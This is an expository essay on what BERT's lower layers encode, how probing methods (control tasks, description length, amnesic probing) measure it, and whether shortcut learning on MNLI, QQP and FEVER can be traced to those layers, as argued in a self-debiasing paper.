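# What the lower layers of BERT encode, and whether shortcut learning starts there

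## BERT's layers, shortcut learning and the argument that connects them

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google released in 2018. It turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), which a classifier can use to categorize the text or compare it with another. The model computes these vectors in a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. Many researchers have since examined what information the vectors contain at each layer. A common summary of their work is that the lower layers carry mainly information about words and syntax, and the upper layers more about meaning.

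Other researchers found that BERT, once trained for a particular task, often reaches the right answer through superficial cues, such as the number of words two sentences share. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) connected this finding to the research on BERT's layers in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (NLU is natural language understanding). If the cues are lexical and syntactic, and the lower layers hold that kind of information, then the lower layers should be a good place to look for the cues. How far this holds depends on how BERT passes information from one layer to the next and on what counts as a shortcut.

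### From text to label

Most of the research concerns BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions. It has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million adjustable weights (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million weights.

BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It places a special token, [CLS], in front of the input and a separator token between sentences, so that a pair of sentences enters the model as one sequence. Each token then receives an embedding, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence. The embedding does not yet contain any information about the neighbouring words.

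BERT's layers add context from other tokens to each token's representation. Their design comes almost unchanged from the Transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer has two parts, the first of which, self-attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes query, key and value vectors for each token. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens in the input, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The formula for all tokens is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of dimensions in each key. Every layer of BERT-base runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results.

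The second part is a feed-forward network, which treats each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to 768. The output is the token's hidden state at that layer. Attention in BERT runs in both directions and across the separator, so a token in the second sentence can draw on any token in the first from layer 1 onwards. In principle, the lower layers can therefore compare the words in two sentences.

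A residual connection around each of the two parts adds the part's input to its output. Vaswani and colleagues write the result as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the input, Sublayer is the attention or feed-forward step, and LayerNorm rescales the sum. Each layer thus adds a correction to the hidden state it receives, and earlier content passes upward by default until later corrections cancel or outweigh it. This makes it somewhat hard to tie information to a particular layer. A cue found in layer 9 may have been there since layer 2, and finding word-level information in the lower layers does not show that it is absent from the higher ones. "Lower layers" here means those nearest the input, roughly layers 1 to 4 of 12.

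BERT acquires its general abilities in pretraining, on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from the English Wikipedia. The main task is to recover missing words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. BERT then predicts the original token at each picked position from the final hidden state there. In a second task, it predicts whether one passage followed another in the source text, using the final hidden state of [CLS]. Neither task specifies which layer should hold which kind of information, so any order the layers show is a by-product of training.

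Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task. Devlin and colleagues add a single classification layer on top of the final [CLS] state and train the whole model on labelled examples, typically for three passes over the data. For a task with three labels, the added layer has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Training adjusts these together with all 110 million existing weights, so the model could in principle learn a shortcut at any depth. But the classifier's only input is the output of layer 12, so a lower layer can influence the label only through the layers above it.

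### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network classifies new pictures with the same arrangement very well, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes swap places, because it learned location rather than shape.

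In language, the number of shared words can play the same role as the location. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) includes the questions "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which use the same six words but differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model to detect duplicate questions, and it labelled these two as paraphrases. The rule that questions with many shared words have the same meaning gives the right label for most pairs in the training data, but not for this pair.

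Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, measured this cue as the number of shared words divided by the length of the longer sentence. They call a pair biased if the ratio is above 70% and the label is "duplicate", or below 30% and the label is "non-duplicate". The shortcut gives the right answer on these pairs. Pairs with ratios in the same ranges but the opposite labels are anti-biased, including the two questions about good and bad people, which have a ratio of 100%.

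Geirhos and colleagues separate shortcuts from overfitting, a distinction that matters for the argument about layers. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on out-of-distribution data, which is collected or constructed differently. Researchers therefore cannot detect a shortcut from scores on ordinary test data.

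A shortcut can form only if the data contain a predictive cue and the network learns to rely on it. The usual training objective does little to prevent that reliance. Geirhos and colleagues note that this objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. Adding more data of the same kind rarely removes the cue.

### Three tasks and the tests that break their shortcuts

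Most work on shortcuts in BERT uses the same three tasks. Each has a large training set with a known weakness and a separate test set where exploiting that weakness no longer helps.

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The usual training set is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, assembled from ten genres of written and spoken English. According to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), crowd workers wrote each hypothesis and its label in response to a given premise. The roughly 393,000 training pairs divide evenly among the three labels. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspect that this way of collecting data encourages shortcuts. Among the training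 pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, they counted 2,158 in which the premise entails the hypothesis and 261 in which it does not.

The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and half of them break one of three simple rules about shared words and word order. For instance, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

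Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The training set, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has about 400,000 pairs of real questions from Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so attending to word order does little to help a model. To build PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), Zhang and colleagues swapped words within sentences, and for the Wikipedia part they also translated sentences into German and back. Five people then judged each pair.

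PAWS scores from different papers are not always comparable, because PAWS has a Quora part and a Wikipedia part, and not everyone tests on the same one. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), a paper on reducing shortcut use, uses the Quora part, whose development set has 677 pairs. Wang and colleagues list 8,000 test pairs, the size of the Wikipedia test set.

The third task is fact verification, in which a model receives a claim and a passage of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. *FEVER* (2018) introduced the dataset of the same name. According to *CFEVER* (2024), a paper on a Chinese counterpart, annotators produced FEVER's 185,445 claims by rewriting sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages. The shortcut here is the wording of the claim, which often reveals the label without any comparison of the two texts. In *Elastic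 weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached 61.5% accuracy after training on the claims alone, compared with 88.9% with the evidence. Without the "insufficient" class, the figures were 79.1% and 92.2%.

FEVER Symmetric, from *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), prevents a model that sees only the claim from predicting the label better than chance. It adds new claim-evidence pairs to the original ones so that every claim and every piece of evidence appears with each label. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) also describes this construction.

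Ghaddar and colleagues report the following accuracies for ordinary BERT-base, before any attempt to correct it:

| Task | Training set | Accuracy on matching data | Out-of-distribution test | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | MNLI | 84.5% | HANS | 62.4% |
| Paraphrase identification | QQP | 91.0% | PAWS | 33.5% |
| Fact verification | FEVER | 85.6% | FEVER Symmetric | 55.1% |

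The overall HANS score of 62.4% is weaker than it looks. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, BERT got almost every pair right in the half where the simple rules work. If the same holds here, accuracy on the other half is about 25%. On the Quora part of PAWS, Zhang and colleagues measured 33% accuracy for BERT. Only 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have done nearly as well.

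### The argument, step by step

These scores establish that fine-tuned BERT relies on something that fails outside the training distribution. They contain no information about which layers are involved. Ghaddar and colleagues needed an answer to that question for a practical reason. They wanted a bias model, that is, a deliberately weak classifier that picks out the examples a shortcut can solve, and they proposed to attach it to a low layer of the very model they were training. Their justification takes only a few lines. Written out in full, it has four steps:

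1. The bottom layers of BERT mainly encode lexical and syntactic information.
2. The shortcuts in the datasets consist of such information.
3. Models like BERT quickly overfit to it.
4. The bottom layers therefore show what a shortcut-using model would use, and can serve as the input of a bias model.

The first and third steps appear in one sentence, which the paper presents as an "intuition". The second step comes from the paper's introduction, which describes the cues as "spurious surface lexical-syntactic features". The fourth step is a hypothesis, and the paper's experiments test whether a training method based on it works.

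For step 1, Ghaddar and colleagues cite *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), which fits only in part. Jawahar and colleagues place surface features (sentence length and which words occur in the sentence) in the bottom layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. They also report that the lower layers capture information about phrases, which is a local kind of syntax. But *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, finds wide agreement that syntax as a whole is most prominent in the middle layers. Jawahar and colleagues also examined BERT as it comes out of pretraining, whereas step 4 concerns a model during fine-tuning.

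How much this weakens the argument depends on the shortcut. Word overlap in QQP and telltale words in FEVER claims require little more than word identity, so for these the first step need only claim that the bottom layers make word identity available. That weaker claim would not be enough for a rule that depends on how a sentence divides into clauses, and HANS also tests for a rule of this kind.

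Step 3 uses "overfit" loosely. By the definitions of Geirhos and colleagues, a model that scores 84.5% on fresh MNLI examples and then fails on HANS has learned a shortcut rather than overfitted. The HANS results, which Ghaddar and colleagues cite at this point, don't support "quickly" either, because McCoy and colleagues tested fully trained models.

The argument depends most on the word "mainly" in step 1. A classifier on a low layer is a useful bias model only if it solves the easy examples and fails on the hard ones. If the low layers also offered everything the proper solution requires, the classifier would be a good one and would not single out any examples. The argument therefore depends at least as much on what is missing from the lower layers, or hard to extract from them, as on what is present. Wang and colleagues make this explicit in their version, in which low and high layers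 share the biased features but low layers have fewer of the other features.

The four steps do not imply the stronger claim that the overfitting itself starts in the lower layers. Step 4 is about what a classifier can read from a low layer, whereas the stronger claim is that the full model's dependence on the cue first forms in the lower layers and carries over to the upper ones.

The word "not" illustrates the difference. According to McCoy and colleagues, it often appears in the contradiction examples of standard inference datasets, and a model may learn to answer "contradiction" wherever it occurs. The word is available to BERT from the embeddings upward. Fine-tuning could link it to the label in layer 2, in layer 11 or in the final classification weights. In all three cases, a separate classifier on layer 3 could find the word and learn the same rule, so its success doesn't show where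 fine-tuning made the link.

Ghaddar and colleagues add noise to the suspect hidden states at layer 3 to keep the main model from "overfitting to these features at subsequent layers". On this wording, the cue is present at layer 3 and the overfitting happens above it, so they do not make the stronger claim that shortcut learning starts in the low layers. "Starts" can also refer to the first hours of training rather than the first layers of the network, and a model could pick up a shortcut very early in training with weights near the top. If the dependence on the shortcut forms in the high layers, a detector on a low layer may still work, but a repair confined to the weights of the low layers could leave the shortcut intact.

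## What it means for a layer to encode something

Researchers use "encode" for three different claims. For example, saying that layer 3 encodes the tense of a sentence's main verb can mean that the information is present, so that a person who had only layer 3's hidden states could in principle work out the tense. It can also mean that the tense is easy to extract, so that a simple probe trained on little data predicts it correctly. Or it can mean that BERT uses the tense at layer 3, so that its output would change if those hidden states no longer carried it.

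A model can use only information that is present, but most other inferences between the claims are invalid. Information can be present in a form that no simple probe can extract, and a probe can extract information that has no effect on the output. Nearly all the evidence for step 1 comes from probes, which measure extractability.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, used a typical probing method on RoBERTa and other 12-layer language models. They sampled 1,200 sentences per class, labeled for a property such as past or present tense. They ran each sentence through the model with its weights fixed and saved the hidden state of [CLS] after every layer. For each layer, they trained several small classifiers to predict the label from that vector, kept the one that did best on a development set,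 and recorded its accuracy on a separate test set. This gives 12 accuracies per property. A report that layer 9 encodes tense best usually means that the ninth accuracy is the highest.

For a property of single words, such as part of speech, researchers give the probe the hidden state of the word's own token. The simplest probe is linear and computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the hidden state, A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants, and softmax turns the results into a probability for each label. With 45 part-of-speech tags and the 768 numbers in each BERT-base hidden state, A has 34,560 weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more nonlinear hidden layers and can learn more complicated rules. Either probe receives only one vector at a time, so any information it gets about the context must come from that vector.

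### Every layer contains the whole sentence

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) showed that the mere presence of information about a property can hardly distinguish one layer from another. The paper measures the information that a hidden state R carries about a property T as the mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence S can yield more information about T than S itself contains. BERT computes its hidden states from S alone, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

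The reverse also holds if no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states. Someone could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the hidden states and work out whatever it reveals about T, so the two quantities are equal. The assumption is mild because different sentences will almost never give identical lists of real numbers, though Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The proof does not depend on the number of layers, so it applies to layer 2 as much as to layer 12. Under the same assumption, it applies even to a single token's hidden state, except for the embeddings below layer 1. These carry no context, so the embedding of [CLS] is the same for every input.

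A perfect probe would therefore score the same on every layer from 1 to 12. When real probes score differently across layers, the difference reflects how easy the information is to extract, meaning how complex a probe has to be and how much data it needs. Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that measuring information requires the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker one underestimates how much information is there.

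Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much multilingual BERT reveals about parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech falls from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT. In Basque, however, 0.29 bits remain with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. The true uncertainty cannot be higher with BERT, because BERT's hidden state determines the word, which determines the fastText vector. They attribute the discrepancy to finite training data. Even their best probes therefore partly measured how easy the information was to learn.

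### A hidden state with two numbers

A probe can miss information that is fully present in a hidden state. For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. It completely determines both properties of interest, the value of a and the product ab, which is +1 if the two numbers agree and −1 if they differ.

A linear probe for a puts a positive weight on the first number and none on the second, and it is always right. For the product, a alone gives the right answer in two of the four cases, and so does b, so standard training drives both weights to zero. The probe then assigns a probability of one half to each answer and scores 50%. (Hand-picked weights could get three of the four cases right, but no linear rule gets all four.)

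An MLP probe with two hidden units can compute ab exactly. The units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b). Their sum is 2 if a and b are equal and 0 if they differ, so subtracting 1 gives ab. A probe of the same size can also compute a, as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a).

Suppose the next layer computes the product ab and appends it to the hidden state as a third number. The linear probe's accuracy on ab rises from 50% to 100%. The MLP probe's accuracy stays at 100%, and the hidden state still contains two bits of information. A researcher with only the linear probe might report that agreement "emerges" in the second layer, but the information was already present in the first layer, and the second only made it extractable by a linear probe. The example is relevant to shortcuts because word overlap also depends on agreement between two parts of the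 input, whereas a telltale word such as "not" is more like the single value a.

### Controls against misleading accuracy

A probe's high accuracy may owe little to what the language model learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined ELMo, a slightly older language model with a layer of context-free word vectors (layer 0) and two contextual layers above it. As one control, they put an untrained network with random weights on top of the same word vectors. A linear probe on this network still got 96.3% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2, so training the contextual layers added less than one point. Training mattered more for dependency edges, the links between each word and the word it depends on. Accuracy on these was 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on layer 1. This comparison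 helps researchers separate the effect of training the contextual layers from what the word vectors and the architecture already provide.

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), it learns that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb", without any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these random tags from language, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

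Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the MLP could have memorized most of the answers.

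Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, but its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4, compared with 26.0 on layer 1). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the lower layer and that probes use it. If so, a good score for a syntactic property on a low layer may partly reflect lexical information, which step 1 of the argument does not separate from syntactic information.

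Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks, arguing that memorizing words is a legitimate part of knowing a language and that selectivity favours probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. By that result, the method would count as unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still used, with random labels designed around whatever trivial cue a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the random labels depended on a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, because a probe could have exploited that position. For claims about BERT's lower layers, the obvious cue to control for is word identity.

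*Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that accuracy and complexity are each easy to game when used alone. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine them in one number. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label y a probability of p(y | x), where x is the hidden state, sending that label takes −log₂ p(y | x) bits. This is zero bits if the probability is one, and one bit if it is one half.

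But Bob doesn't have the probe. In the online version of the method, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on these labels and use them to transmit the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount each time, until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is the description length, which measures how extractable the labels are. A probe that is accurate after a few examples gives a shorter code than one that needs most of the dataset, even if both end at the same accuracy. Another version, the variational code, includes the complexity of the probe's weights in the description length, and it led to similar results.

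ELMo's layer 0 shows the benefit of measuring description length. An MLP probe reached 93.7% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, so judged by accuracy, the word vectors would seem to encode the random tags better. But the online code, which measures description length, took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong result in eight and description length in none. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the random seed, while description length separated them consistently. This instability is a concern for BERT too, because the differences between its layers can be tiny. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn point to published accuracies for tense that differ by at most 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

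### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

None of these controls shows that a model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models retain properties that their task does not require. They trained natural language inference models only on the 69,652 MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is constant in these data, so it cannot help a model choose a label. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large random sample of MNLI. They then probed the sentence vectors of both versions for tense, using different verbs to train and test the probe so that it could not rely on memorizing them.

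For one model, the probe's accuracy for tense was 82.79% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.93% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. When the constant property was the number (singular or plural) of the subject, the accuracies were 78.81% and 79.53%, and for the number of the object they were 75.48% and 76.11%. Much of this information came from the models' initial pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained on all of MNLI, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%.

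The experiment's automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time, so some of the "past-tense" sentences were probably in another tense. An artificial task avoids this problem. A model received two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it in the model's vectors well above chance.

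These models were simpler than BERT and either added up word vectors or processed them with an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. The finding probably carries over to BERT, which starts fine-tuning with far more pretrained information than word vectors contain. If so, a probe that finds word overlap or negation in layer 3 of a fine-tuned model does not show that the model's decisions depend on either.

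In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT-base itself uses a property by removing the property from the hidden states and measuring how much BERT's word predictions got worse. They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the final hidden state. The classifier's weights identify directions in the 768-dimensional space along which the labels differ, so they removed the hidden states' components along those directions. They repeated this with new classifiers until one was at most one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

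The table shows the results for text without masked words, where BERT normally predicts about 94% of the words correctly. The figures in brackets are the accuracy from always guessing the most common label.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
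| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named-entity label | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A linear probe can detect both the 12 parts of speech and the starts of phrases. Removing the parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the phrase starts did not lower it. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word-prediction accuracy, although six properties are too few to establish much. The result for phrases also depends on the task, since removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point when BERT had to fill in masked words, as in pretraining.

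The layers where BERT most uses a property can also differ from those where a probe best extracts it. When words were masked, removing information about the 12 parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but a probe could extract that information accurately only towards the last layers.

The main objection to this method is that it can remove more than the property it targets. In the earlier example of a hidden state with two numbers, suppose that a and b now agree 90% of the time and that the model's output depends only on b. Once a is gone, a classifier can still predict it from b with 90% accuracy, so the procedure removes b too. The output then falls to chance, which makes it look as though the model had used a.

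Removing the dependency labels takes out 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions does almost as much damage. As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully, to 97.3%, for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels must have destroyed other information too. Even a full recovery doesn't rule out such damage, because the retrained layer may use the labels to compensate for it.

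The method can also remove too little, because it finds only linear information. In the original example, where a and b are independent, a linear classifier for the product ab scores 50% before anything is removed, so the procedure would remove nothing and the next layer could still compute the product. Something similar may happen in BERT. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

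Removing a shortcut cue is especially likely to remove too much, because a cue that predicts the label usually correlates with the features a sound solution would use. Path patching replaces a hidden state with one from another input along a chosen route through the network, so it doesn't require deleting a property.

### What the first step can mean

The first step fails if it is a claim about what information is present. If a sentence can in principle be recovered from layer 2, so can any information about meaning that the sentence contains, which means layer 2 does not hold "mainly" lexical and syntactic information. Probes also can't establish the first step as a claim about what information BERT uses. BERT certainly uses word information from its lower layers in some way, since the upper layers have no other source. But finding out which layers turn a cue into a label requires interventions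 on a fine-tuned model, and Elazar and colleagues studied word prediction in a model without fine-tuning.

The remaining sense of "encode" is extractability, or how easily a probe can recover a property from a layer. A probe on a low layer can recover lexical and some syntactic properties with little data and a simple rule, but it needs more data or a more complex rule to recover properties of meaning. This is also the sense that matters for a bias model, which works like a probe trained on the task's own labels.

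The claim then holds only for a given type of classifier and a given amount of training data. Zhu and colleagues used 1,200 sentences per class, but a bias model trained on MNLI can use about a hundred times as many. With a hidden layer and that much data, a bias model might extract information from layer 3 that a linear probe misses, and would then get some of the anti-biased examples right. Evidence that semantic properties are hard to extract from the low layers therefore has to come from classifiers about as powerful as the bias model.

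## Whether BERT's layers run from surface to syntax to meaning

Two papers from 2019 are the main support for the idea that BERT's layers progress from surface features through syntax to meaning. Jawahar and colleagues probed each layer for ten properties of sentences. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used a different kind of probe and compared BERT to a pipeline. In this older design, a program tags parts of speech, then parses the sentence, and then works out who did what to whom. Niu and colleagues later reanalysed both papers and found clear support only for separating surface properties from the rest.

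### Ten properties at each layer

Jawahar and colleagues probed the [CLS] state after every layer of pretrained BERT-base for ten properties. These properties come from SentEval, a public set of tests for sentence vectors, and fall into three groups.

The surface group covers sentence length and word content (which words occur in the sentence). The syntactic group covers the depth of the parse tree, the sequence of phrases at the top of that tree (such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase) and bigram shift, which tests whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. The semantic group covers the tense of the main verb and whether its subject and object are singular or plural. It also includes odd man out, which tests whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb, and coordination inversion, which tests whether two joined clauses have swapped places.

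The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Property | Group | Layer 1 | Best of layers 1–4 | Peak (layer) | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 | 96.2 (3) | 69.5 |
| Word content | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 (4) | 49.1 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 35.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 (6) | 34.7 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | 63.6 | 71.5 | 84.1 (7) | 76.5 |
| Bigram shift | Syntactic | 50.3 | 74.4 | 87.0 (9) | 86.4 |
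| Tense | Semantic | 82.2 | 87.6 | 90.0 (9) | 89.5 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 77.6 | 82.5 | 88.1 (6) | 84.0 |
| Object number | Semantic | 76.7 | 81.4 | 82.2 (7) | 78.7 |
| Odd man out | Semantic | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.2 (12) | 65.2 |
| Coordination inversion | Semantic | 53.9 | 59.3 | 78.7 (9) | 74.9 |

The two surface properties peak at layers 3 and 4 and then become harder to extract. Accuracy on sentence length falls 27 points by layer 12. The other eight properties all peak at layer 6 or higher.

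But a property's peak layer is a poor guide to how far the lower layers fall short. The best of layers 1 to 4 comes within 2.4 points of the peak for tense, 0.8 for object number and 0.7 for tree depth. The lower layers fall short by more than ten points on only three properties: coordination inversion, bigram shift and top constituents. The first is grouped as semantic and the other two as syntactic, but all three concern the order of words, phrases or clauses. The two PAWS questions about good and bad people also differ in word order.

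As a control, Jawahar and colleagues repeated the probing on a BERT with random weights. For sentence length, the random network reached 92.3% accuracy at layer 3 and 90.9% at layer 12, compared with 69.5% for the trained model at layer 12. The architecture alone therefore makes length easy to extract, and they suggest that training replaces some of this simple information with more complex information. For word content, the random network never exceeded 0.5%, so nearly all of the trained model's accuracy comes from training.

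The control also changes which layer looks best. For subject number, raw accuracy peaks at layer 6, but the gain over the random network is largest at layer 9. For object number, raw accuracy peaks at layer 7, but the gain is largest at layer 1, where the random network performs worst. Object number could therefore belong near the middle of BERT or at the bottom, depending on the measure.

### Why word content starts so low

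Word content is a surface property, but accuracy on it is only 24.9% at layer 1 and rises to 65.0% at layer 2. The input contains the words from the start, so missing words can't explain the low score at layer 1.

The likely explanation is that Jawahar and colleagues probed [CLS], though this explanation is an inference and not theirs. [CLS] starts with the same vector for every sentence, and by the end of layer 1 only one attention step has added information from the other tokens. Each head combines all tokens into one weighted sum, from which individual words are hard to recover. Layer 2 adds a second step, in which the other tokens' vectors already contain some context.

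If this is right, the 24.9% measures how much word information has reached [CLS], and a probe on the words' own tokens could identify the words much better at layer 1. Other properties may show the same delay. Accuracy on bigram shift, for instance, is at chance at layer 1, perhaps because [CLS] has not yet received enough information about word order.

### Phrases, verb agreement and trees

To study phrases, Jawahar and colleagues took 3,000 labelled phrases and 500 other word sequences from CoNLL 2000, a dataset for splitting text into short phrases. They combined the hidden states of the first and last tokens of each sequence instead of using [CLS]. They then used the k-means algorithm to group the resulting vectors into ten clusters by similarity, without using the labels. Normalized mutual information measures how well such clusters match the phrase types, from 0 for no relation to 1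 for a perfect match. It fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.19 at layer 12. Jawahar and colleagues base their claim about phrases in the lower layers on this decline.

*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) found nearly the opposite on the same dataset. It used linear probes to mark where phrases begin and end and what type each phrase is. Their score rose from 75.6 at layer 1 to 92.6 at layer 7 and was still 89.4 at layer 12.

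K-means groups vectors by whatever distinguishes them most, which at layer 1 is probably the identity of the words. The first word often indicates the type of phrase, as "the" does for a noun phrase. In higher layers, other information may dominate the similarities between vectors, while a trained probe can still find the direction that separates phrase types. The clustering result is therefore weak evidence that the lower layers encode phrase types best, because it may mostly reflect lexical information.

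Jawahar and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement. They masked the verb and trained a classifier on its hidden state to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The task is harder when nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The table gives the accuracy in percent by how many such nouns there are.

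| Layer | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 53.0 | 33.0 | 29.1 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 48.9 | 45.5 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 46.4 |

A classifier on layer 1 is right 91% of the time when no noun interferes. With four interfering nouns, it is wrong 80% of the time, much worse than guessing. It has probably learned to match the verb to nearby nouns, which is a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues use the term. Layer 8 does much better on the difficult sentences but only slightly better on the easy ones. A bias model on a low layer would need this pattern, although the task here is subject-verb agreement in a pretrained model.

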